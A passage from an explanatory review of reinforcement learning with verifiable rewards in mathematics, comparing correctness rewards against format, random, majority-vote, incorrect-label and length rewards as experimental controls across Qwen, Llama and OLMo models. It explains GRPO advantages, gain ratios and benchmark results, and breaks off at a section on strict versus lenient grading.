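# Format, reasoning-pattern and self-generated rewards as controls for correctness rewards in language model training

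## Training on checkable answers, and what a substitute reward can test

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of improving language models by giving them problems that software can mark automatically. Most of the research uses mathematics, because a maths problem usually has one short final answer that a program can easily compare with a reference answer. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks every attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. The training includes no worked solutions, so the only outside information about the answer is the mark, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This mark is the correctness reward, which many papers call the ground-truth or gold reward.

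Models trained this way score much higher on mathematics tests. To test whether this is because correctness rewards taught them to reason better, researchers since 2025 have repeated the training with a substitute reward that doesn't depend on the reference answer. The substitute might give 1 to any response that presents its answer in the required form, or to any response that gives the model's own most frequent answer. Some of these runs raised scores nearly as much as training with correctness rewards.

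### From marks to updates

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops the critic, a saving that *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the loss functions used in such training, points out, and compares each response with the other responses to the same problem. It samples a group of them, often 8 or 16, from the current model and computes for each one an advantage:

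advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in that response, and a negative one lowers it. The magnitude of the advantage determines how strongly. Clipping limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and many implementations add a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

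Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, about 0.484. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, which is about +1.29. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. So there are three strong pushes up and five weaker pushes down, and they sum to zero. (Conventions for the standard deviation vary. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside it gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

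A format reward instead gives 1 to any response that has something inside \boxed{}, the typesetting command that draws a frame around a final answer. If seven of the eight responses have a box, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. Each boxed response then gets +0.38, whether its answer is right or wrong. The unboxed response gets −2.65, even if its mathematics is the best in the group.

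The −2.65 is large because of the division by the group's standard deviation. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a nearly unanimous group has a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a flaw because it weights questions differently for no good reason. But these large advantages do not make the group's total update larger. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with 0-or-1 rewards the update from one group equals its standard deviation multiplied by a contrast, which is the average direction that makes the rewarded responses more likely minus the same average for the unrewarded ones. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split, 0.48 when three of eight responses are rewarded, and 0.33 when seven of eight are.

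The contrast in that formula includes every difference between the two sets of responses, not just the one the experimenter meant to reward. A format reward can therefore change more than format. For example, if a response has no boxed answer because it rambled until it reached the length limit, making that response less likely also discourages rambling.

When all eight responses have a box, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens when all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal for this reason on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards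 such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with both correct and wrong answers.

A format reward provides little training signal once the model has learned the format, because a group of responses that all earn the same reward provides none. If each response earns its reward with probability *p*, all *G* responses in a group earn the same reward with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a model that boxes 99% of its answers, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. A correctness reward continues to produce groups with mixed rewards as long as there are problems that the model solves only sometimes.

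### Changing only the reward

A training run with a substitute reward is an experimental control. The experimenter keeps the starting model, the problems and the algorithm the same and changes only the rule that assigns rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison of rewards, used this design. So did *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), whose two training runs started from the same model and used the same 256 problems at every step, one with the correctness reward and the other with a majority-vote reward.

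A control is useful because RLVR does more to a model than reward right answers. It trains the model on its own outputs, under one prompt, with a length limit and a checker that looks for the answer in one place. In the correctness-rewarded run of Wilson and colleagues, the share of responses with an answer the checker could extract rose from 67% at the first step to 84% at the eighth, though it slipped back later. Over the same eight steps, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer was right went from 34.4% to 34.8%. A before-and-after comparison counts all of these effects as improvement at mathematics, which a comparison with a format-rewarded run would avoid.

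If the control run gains nothing, the ordinary run's gain depended on something that only the correctness reward supplied. If the control gains just as much, a gain of that size did not require information about correctness, at least for that model on that test. The ordinary run may still have used that information, because the two rewards could produce the same gain in different ways.

How much a matching gain shows also depends on which substitute reward produced it. A random reward, assigned by a coin flip for each response, carries no information about whether the answer is correct. A format reward carries very little, and it carries some only because a checker that reads just the box marks a correct but unboxed answer as wrong. Gains from rewards like these suggest that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) already had the ability, or that the test measured something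 other than ability.

A majority-vote reward, by contrast, favors whichever answer is most common. If the three correct attempts among the earlier eight answer 42 and the five wrong ones answer 17, 17, 30, 9 and 12, the most common answer is 42. Every response then gets the same reward as it would under the correctness reward, and the advantages are again +1.29 for right responses and −0.77 for wrong ones. If all five wrong attempts had answered 17, each wrong response would have had an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29.

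The majority-vote reward is therefore a noisy version of the correctness reward, and often a close match to it. Wilson and colleagues compared the two on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. The rewards differed for only 7.5% of responses. Because they agree so often, a majority-vote reward cannot show that correctness is irrelevant.

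Rewards for confidence, like rewards for agreement, carry some information about correctness. One measure of confidence is self-certainty, the average distance of the model's next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. When Wilson and colleagues used self-certainty to pick the winning answer in each group, the marks differed from the correctness marks for 23.3% of responses. This is considerably worse than the plain vote, but well below the 50% expected from random marking. Experiments with agreement and confidence test whether a model's own judgement can replace an answer key, which is useful where no key exists, while experiments with format and random rewards test whether the training needs any information about the answers at all.

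### Tests, measures and models

Three tests recur throughout this research. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems from the larger MATH collection, 134 of them at its hardest level. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are for school pupils. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder and has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than three percentage points. To reduce noise, researchers average scores over repeated attempts. Shao and colleagues used eight attempts per problem on AMC, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used sixteen on all its tests. Averaging does not correct for test problems that a model saw in earlier training, which is how *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) explains some unreliable results.

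Two measures use several attempts at each problem instead of one. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, and maj@k is the share on which the most common answer among k attempts is right. The two can disagree. A problem with three correct attempts out of eight always counts as solved under pass@8. Under maj@8, it counts as solved if the five wrong answers all differ, but not if they are all the same.

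Nearly all the models come from three families with downloadable weights. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the default choice in this field. Its Qwen2.5-Math versions were pretrained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, on top of the 18 trillion used for the general Qwen2.5 models. Llama is from Meta, and Rahman and colleagues trained its instruction-tuned versions because the base versions did not reliably follow the required format. OLMo is from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the models' training data. *Olmo 3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes a later release that includes versions made for controlled experiments with reinforcement learning on a base model.

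### The gain ratio

The obvious summary of a control experiment is a ratio:

gain ratio = (score with the substitute − starting score) / (score with the correctness reward − starting score)

Wilson and colleagues define "recovery" as the gain from a substitute reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward. If a model starts at 50% and reaches 80% with the correctness reward and 74% with a substitute, recovery is 24/30, or 80%. The ratio is useful, but it is easy to misread as meaning that 80% of the improvement had nothing to do with correctness.

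On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with the correctness reward, 21.4 with a random reward and 13.8 with a format reward. The random and format gains are 74% and 47% of the correctness gain. These percentages add up to 121%, so they can't be separate shares of it. The ways these rewards raise the score overlap. If the model used to fail a problem because it never stated an answer, almost any reward may fix that, and the problem is then included in full in each run's gain. Two runs can also reach the same score by fixing different problems.

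The ratio also depends heavily on the starting score. Wilson and colleagues collected results for a self-certainty reward from earlier work, averaged over MATH-500 and an easier set of school word problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 4.6 to 62.1 with that reward and to 65.4 with the correctness reward, a ratio of 95%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 56.2 to 60.0 and 60.4 respectively, a ratio of 90%. The ratios are similar even though the self-certainty reward raised the Qwen model's score by 57.5 points and the Llama model's by 3.8. When the correctness reward adds so few points, a small difference in score also changes the ratio a lot. A majority-vote reward took the same Llama model to 59.1, less than a point below the self-certainty run, and its ratio was 69%.

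A starting score that is too low pushes the ratio towards 100%, because it adds the same number of points to the substitute's gain and the correctness reward's gain. If the substitute really adds 2 points and the correctness reward adds 10, the ratio is 20%. If a badly chosen prompt then makes the untrained model score 20 points too low, the apparent gains are 22 and 30, and the ratio is 73%.

The share of the correctness reward's gain that a substitute recovers also depends on the test and the measure. RESTRAIN, a self-training method that uses no reference answers, recovered 97% of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base over six tests, but only about 80% over the four mathematics tests among them. The paired runs of Wilson and colleagues show a larger difference from the measure alone, with the same two models tested on the same 500 problems from MATH-500. On single attempts, the majority-vote run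 gained 23.7 points and the correctness run 26.2, a ratio of 90%. On maj@64, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points, a ratio of 26%. At the training steps where a reliable estimate was possible, the two rewards pushed the model in the same direction, within measurement error.

A ratio above 100% is usually a sign that something besides the reward changed. TTRL, a majority-vote method, had a ratio of 111% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it had trained on the test questions (without their answers), while the correctness-rewarded model used for comparison had trained on other problems.

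Finally, the ratio depends on when training stops. In the Shao experiment, the format reward's figures changed between versions of the work. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the paper's co-authors, gave an early gain of 19.8 points against 24.6 for the correctness reward, a ratio of 80%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's critique of several RLVR papers quoted a version with 16.4 against 28.8, or 57%. The June 2025 paper had 13.8 against 29.1, which is the 47% above. The chart in Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work, shows scores after 150 training steps, and the June paper's chart shows them after 300. Other details may also have changed between versions, but the pattern is what one would expect if the format run's scores had peaked and begun to fall while the correctness run's were still rising.

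## Five rewards compared on the same models

Shao and colleagues, mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, ran the broadest comparison of rewards, and it started much of the debate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the correctness reward and with four substitutes, then did the same with nine other models. The paper was released in June 2025, revised in February 2026, and appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference.

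### How the runs differed

All the runs used GRPO and drew their problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of competition mathematics. At each step the model attempted 64 problems 16 times each, and the resulting 1,024 responses supplied eight successive updates. A 300-step run therefore produced about 307,000 responses, which took roughly a day on eight GPUs. The four substitutes, like the correctness reward, gave either 0 or 1:

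- The majority-vote reward gave 1 for matching a label fixed in advance. The untrained model answered each problem 64 times, and its most common answer became the label for the whole run.
- The format reward looked only for a filled \boxed{}, which the model's standard prompt asks for anyway.
- The incorrect-label reward used majority-vote labels too, but only on problems where the label was wrong. A response earned 1 by giving that particular wrong answer.
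- The random reward was a fair coin flip.

The incorrect-label reward favors a single wrong answer, the one the model already gives most often, and gives 0 to every other answer, including the right one. It differs from the "inverted" reward, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests separately and which reverses the correctness reward by giving 1 to every wrong answer.

This run is also a less clean control than the others because it changed the problems as well as the reward. It used only problems that the model's majority vote got wrong, so they were harder for the model on average.

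### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table gives the gain in percentage points halfway through the run and at the end, with the gain ratio for each substitute.

| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Ratio | Gain at step 300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +28.8 | | +29.1 | |
| Majority vote | +27.0 | 94% | +27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect label | +24.2 | 84% | +24.1 | 83% |
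| Random | +15.6 | 54% | +21.4 | 74% |
| Format | +22.0 | 76% | +13.8 | 47% |

Three of the runs made essentially all their progress by step 150. In the second half, the format-reward run lost eight points and the random-reward run gained another six, overtaking it.

A score near 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so the final gap between the majority-vote and correctness runs could be due to chance. The 15-point gap between the format and correctness runs is much too large to be explained by chance.

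The ratios do not follow the amount of information each reward carries about the answers. A coin flip carries none and the incorrect labels are misleading, yet both runs finished well ahead of the format run. One likely reason is that the format reward stops providing a training signal, whereas a fair coin keeps giving mixed rewards in 99.997% of groups of 16. But a lack of updates would explain a plateau, not the fall in the format run's score, so something in its later training must have lowered it.

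The majority-vote run gained 27.1 points, but its correct labels may not explain most of that gain, because training only on incorrect labels still gained 24.1 points. The three-point difference doesn't measure how much the correct labels contributed, since the two runs may have improved the model in different ways.

Shao and colleagues also tried a sixth variant, in which they trained the model on a single problem and rewarded it for giving the correct answer. The model gained 26.0 points, or 89% of the gain from using the correctness reward on the full set of problems.

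The paper describes similar trends on AMC. Its June 2025 text gives AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for the format, incorrect-label and random rewards, but these repeat the MATH-500 figures, almost certainly by mistake.

### Newer problems

On the 2024 AIME problems, the correctness reward raised scores by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the incorrect-label and random rewards by 10.2 each. The three substitutes each produced about two thirds of the gain from the correctness reward.

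AIME 2025 is a better test because its problems are newer than the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study. The correctness reward clearly led on these problems, while results for the other rewards ranged from a 0.4-point loss to a 4.5-point gain. A gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra problem solved, and Shao and colleagues caution that differences below about two points may mean nothing.

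They suggest that the 2025 problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so substitute rewards have less to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes that the model had memorized older test problems. Under either explanation, the high ratios on MATH-500 overstate how well the substitutes would do on new problems. This includes the majority-vote reward, whose 93% on MATH-500 makes it look nearly equal to the correctness reward.

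### Other model families

The nine other models were a smaller Qwen2.5-Math, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four versions of Llama 3 and two of OLMo2. The table covers those with a published starting score on MATH-500. "SFT" marks a version that had already been trained on example responses (supervised fine-tuning).

| Model | Starting score | Effect of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | Large gains from all five |
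| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | Gains from all five, but from random only after about 100 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | Clear gains from all except random, which was less dependable |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | Clear gains from all except random, which was less dependable |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | Gains from correctness and majority vote |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8 | Generally little or nothing from the substitutes |
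| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | Substantial gains from correctness only |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | Substantial gains from correctness only; format and incorrect label lowered the score |

Outside the Qwen family, the correctness reward produced gains that the format and random rewards did not. The majority-vote reward worked on one Llama model but not on OLMo2, possibly because it depends on how often the model's most common answer is right, and a model that scores 9% will produce many wrong labels.

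Shao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Math models their official prompt but gave the other models only the problem, which probably partly explains the low starting scores of 3.0% and 9.0%. Low starting scores of this kind inflate gains, so it is striking that OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, gained so little from the format reward.

The failures also call for caution, because they come from one set of training choices. In the single-problem experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8%, while a model that the method's inventors had trained from the same starting point scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to their setup, which left out a term that encourages varied output. If one such choice can change a score by 16 points, a reward that fails on Llama under one recipe might still work under another.

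Three other models had already been through reinforcement learning: two Qwen instruction-tuned models and Tülu 3, a Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained further. All three gained very little from nearly all the rewards, and the Qwen models gained very little even from the correctness reward. Comparing rewards on a model like that is uninformative, because there is almost no gain for a substitute to match.

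Shao and colleagues concluded that training of this kind, at least at the scale of open research, mostly brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which became more common under every substitute reward. On this reading, Llama and OLMo2 gained little because they had no equally useful tendency to strengthen. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, argued in Interconnects that the leading laboratories were already using far more computation for reinforcement learning, and that training at that scale might teach models new behavior.

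Shao and colleagues warned about the field's reliance on Qwen. They tested two published methods, TTRL and the single-problem training, on all ten models. Both worked well on Qwen but often did nothing for the other models. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore report a gain of 20 points that a random reward would also have produced. In the ICML version, Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families and including substitute rewards of this kind as diagnostic controls. They are also firmer in the February 2026 abstract than in the first about what the random-reward gains mean, writing that these "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

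### Why wrong labels and coin flips might help

A standard analysis of marking errors predicts that neither reward should work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic marking, set out the relevant quantity:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers not rewarded)

The training signal is proportional to J. A perfect checker has J = 1. A fair coin rewards half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so J = 0 and the model should drift without learning. The incorrect-label reward goes to some wrong answers and no right ones. If 40% of the wrong answers match the label, J is −0.4, and the theory predicts that accuracy will collapse.

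Some experiments fit this theory well. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the marks reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean marks. When the marks were reversed on half of the questions, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains must therefore have come from something other than a signal separating right answers from wrong ones. The formula also assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and the incorrect-label reward breaks that assumption by rewarding one particular wrong answer.

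Shao and colleagues propose that many incorrect labels are close to the right answer, so the responses that earn the reward contain mostly sound reasoning. The reward also acts partly as a format reward, because a response can match a label only if the checker can find its answer. In their slides, Shao and colleagues add that a few of the "incorrect" labels are correct answers in a form the checker failed to recognize. In another study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the labels that researchers had built from a model's supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.

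Random rewards are harder to explain. GRPO penalizes the unrewarded responses, which are just as good as the rewarded ones, so the average advantage is zero for every kind of response. The fact that most rewarded responses are good therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can push up a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 stops receiving upward pushes at 0.024, while a token at 0.85 would stop only at 1.02, which it can never reach, so random updates gradually favor what the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping, the average gain disappeared, although some runs still reached high scores by luck. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, arguing that clipping makes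 the model's output less varied but does not in itself provide a useful learning signal.

The probability of a reward made surprisingly little difference to the final gain, provided it was above zero. Shao and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and each eventually raised the MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. A probability of zero left the score unchanged because every advantage was then zero. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in each step contains a rewarded response. That response gets an advantage of +3.87, and the other fifteen in its group get −0.26 each.

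### Later tests of random rewards

The division between Qwen and the other model families is less clear in later experiments. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, retested OLMo2-7B, one of the models that had failed to benefit. They used copies saved at different stages of its original training and newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized. Early copies barely improved even with the correctness reward. Later copies improved with the correctness reward but not much with random ones. Once the model had entered mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on higher-quality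 and more task-focused text, some random-reward runs also reached high accuracy. A model's response to random rewards can therefore change with what it has already learned.

Results varied widely between runs. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one from the end of the first stage and one from shortly after mid-training began, on the same stored responses with the same coin flips. When the earlier copy wrote the responses, the later copy's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average, which brought the average gain over all 16 to 4.5 points. When the later copy wrote the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9.

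Chen and colleagues favor the explanation that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it has fewer wrong responses to reward by accident. In this experiment, both copies learned from the same responses, with the same accidental rewards, and still ended up different, so the accuracy of the responses cannot be the whole explanation.

A single good result may thus be weak evidence of a random reward's average effect. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems more dependable, because Shao and colleagues repeated its random-reward training with several random seeds and found consistent gains when clipping was on.

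The training problems may hardly matter. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with a string of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no questions or answers to learn from in the successful runs, so the training must have drawn on what the instruction already led it to do.

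Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reached a related conclusion by changing the range of prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied user-chatbot conversations. They report that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts can improve performance in that domain if the model already tends to answer correctly, but that random rewards on a broad set make its output more random and degrade its abilities. OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong leaning towards mathematics, did not improve with random rewards.

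## Rewarding only the format and length of the answer

Because a strict grader gives a right answer outside \boxed{} the same zero as a wrong one, a model's score is a product:

accuracy = share of responses with a readable answer × share of those answers that are right

In a hypothetical example, a grader can read 65% of a model's responses, and 75% of the readable answers are right, so the model scores 49%. Training then raises the readable share to 98% without making readable answers any more likely to be right. The score rises to 74%, a gain of 25 points.

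The equation always holds, but *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) calls it "descriptive, not causal", because it doesn't explain why the readable share rose. The model may have already been stating right answers in ordinary prose, and training only moved them into the box. Or it may have been hitting the length limit, and training got it to finish. The second change makes the model more useful, but training can produce it without information about which answers are right. A constant 75% can also hide some progress if the newly readable answers are to harder problems.

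### Format alone

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, introduced the single-problem training that Shao and colleagues later tested. As a check on their method, they also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a format reward, which gave 1 whenever the grader could extract an answer. On 1,209 problems from DeepScaleR, this raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.0% and the average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 28.7%. Training on the same problems with the correctness reward raised the scores to 73.6% and 35.9%, so the format reward produced 77% of the correctness reward's gain on MATH-500 and 61% of its gain on the six-test average.

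The format reward did just as well with a single training problem as with many, reaching 65.4% and 29.2%, compared with 72.8% and 35.0% for the correctness reward. This is to be expected of a reward that ignores the answer's content, since the model can practice boxing its answers as well on one problem as on a thousand.

The ratio is much lower on some of the other tests. On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 6.7% to 8.3% with the format reward and to 17.1% with the correctness reward. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science problems, it rose from 8.1% to 17.6% with the format reward and to 32.4% with the correctness reward. Wang and colleagues reported each run at the checkpoint with the best average score, so a later decline like the one in Shao's format run would not show.

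In the format run, the share of MATH-500 responses with a box rose from 60% to 94%, which could mean that the model was already producing the right answers and only failing to box them. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on their single-problem run with the correctness reward, using another model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether each response contained the right answer, boxed or not.

| Training step | Responses with a box | Score from the usual grader | Score from QwQ-32B |
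|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0 | 74.6 |

The untrained model's unboxed responses hardly ever contained a right answer. If many had, QwQ-32B would have scored the model much higher than 36%. The two graders disagreed on only 4.2% of problems at step 0 (21 of 500), and those disagreements nearly cancelled out.

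Wang and colleagues found repetition at the end of about 40% of the 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math model's responses to MATH-500 and about 20% of the 7B model's, but only about 2% of those from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One response to an algebra problem just repeated the word "Highlight". A format reward discourages responses like that, which may partly explain why it helps Qwen2.5-Math so much and Llama so little.

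Nearly all responses were boxed by step 60. After that, the score rose another four points while the share of boxed responses fell slightly.

### Adding a reward for length

A format reward stops providing a signal once every response has the right form. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tried to get past this by also rewarding length. Their format reward, R_f, is 1 if the box contains something that algebra software can parse, and 0 otherwise. The length reward, R_l, depends on x, the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, and on a turning point p, which they normally set at 0.5:

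R_l = 1 − (1 − x/p)², if x ≤ p

R_l = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))², if x > p

This rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response in the right format earns R_f + R_l. One in the wrong format earns R_l if R_l is negative and 0 otherwise, so a good length can't make up for a missing box. A boxed response therefore earns 1.75 at a quarter of the maximum length, 2 at half, 1.5 at three quarters and 0 at the maximum.

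Eight responses with boxed answers will almost always differ in length, so their rewards differ and GRPO gives them nonzero advantages. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even tiny differences in length produce advantages of the usual size.

Xin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 DeepScaleR problems and tested it with greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token.

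| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 50.8 | 42.2 | 36.6 |
| Correctness | 26.7 | 74.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| Format | 26.7 | 72.6 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| Format and length | 33.3 | 76.8 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

For about the first 15 steps, the format run kept pace with the correctness run, and by then the model had made over 85% of its total improvement. The format run then barely improved through step 100. During the first 30 steps, responses got shorter under all three rewards as the model dropped redundant text, including repeated boxes. After that, responses under the length reward grew by 14% on average, and accuracy also rose.

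The format reward's gain ratio here is 91%, compared with the 47% that Shao and colleagues found for the same model. Much of the difference may come from the amount of training. Xin's curves cover about 100 steps with one update each, while Shao's training ran for 300 steps and 2,400 updates, giving the format run far more time to deteriorate.

The format-length run beat the correctness run by 3.8 points on average, but two AIME problems account for 2.2 of those points. When Xin and colleagues trained on the 7,500 MATH training problems instead, the format-length model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, a result they highlight in their abstract. It tied with the correctness model on MATH-500 and scored slightly lower on AMC, so its higher average came entirely from four AIME problems.

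They also tried a length reward made of straight lines, which has the same values as the curved one at zero, half and full length. The model trained with it averaged 51.0, which is close to the correctness run but almost six points below the model trained with the curved reward and slightly below the one trained on format alone. They take the similarity to the correctness run as a sign that the exact shape doesn't matter. But given the gap between the two length rewards, either the shape matters a good deal or results vary by several points from run to run. If they vary that much, the 7B experiment is weak evidence that rewarding length helps.

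The evidence from other model families is better. This table gives averages over the same three tests, with gain ratios in brackets.

| Model | Start | Correctness | Format | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 (87%) | 43.5 (103%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 (77%) | 62.7 (78%) |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 (58%) | 35.7 (85%) |
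| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 (44%) | 31.8 (88%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 (101%) | 13.7 (105%) |

Xin and colleagues report that rewarding only format and length achieves over 90% of the correctness reward's performance on every model. But they compare final scores, which include what the model could do before training. For the 72B model, format and length achieve 97% of the correctness reward's final score but 78% of its gain.

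On Mathstral, the format reward raised the MATH-500 score only from 51.4% to 52.0%. Adding a length reward raised it to 62.8%, a point above the score with the correctness reward. The gain from adding length amounts to 54 problems, too many to attribute to chance in the test. All the models in the table had extra mathematical training, which may be why the format reward did more for this Llama variant than for the ordinary Llama models in Shao's comparison.

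A length reward is easy to get wrong. With the turning point at 0.1, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy rose early on but then fell. When Xin and colleagues reproduced an earlier method that adds a bonus proportional to length to the correctness reward, 52.9% of responses were hitting the length limit by step 54. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a related failure with a format reward. To stop the model from adding gibberish, the reward allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, but this rule could cause training to collapse early.

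### Activating knowledge or adding it

Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning activates knowledge the model already has rather than adding any. This almost has to be true of the format run, because its reward contains no mathematics the model could learn. For the correctness reward, they need a further argument, and the one they give relies mainly on pass@64. If training adds no knowledge, the trained models should solve about the same problems in 64 attempts as the untrained one.

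Every model scored 94.0% or 94.4% on MATH-500, but the untrained model was already at 94.0%, which left little room for any reward to show an effect. There was more room on AIME 2024, where the untrained model solved 63.3% of the problems, the format and format-length models 66.7%, and the correctness model 73.3%. The format and format-length models each solved one more problem than the untrained model, and the correctness model solved three more. These differences are too small to prove that the correctness reward added something or to support the claim that it didn't.

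*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model could already solve each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and it got them right on 23.5% of single attempts. For easy problems, then, reinforcement learning seems to activate an ability the model already has.

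In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a result that is harder to reconcile with the claim. Using Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 AIME problems, they let the untrained model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on single attempts. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The untrained model could therefore choose nearly all of the tokens itself, but it needed the trained model for the rest. Power sampling, which favours outputs to which the untrained model assigns high probability, brought no gain over greedy decoding. Whether those few choices count as new knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but the untrained model did not make them reliably by itself.

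### Marking the same responses twice

Several studies from 2026 separate format from correctness without training a control model. They score the same responses with a strict grader, which accepts an answer only in the required place, and a lenient one, which also accepts answers elsewhere. If only the strict score rises, training has mostly changed where the model puts its answers.

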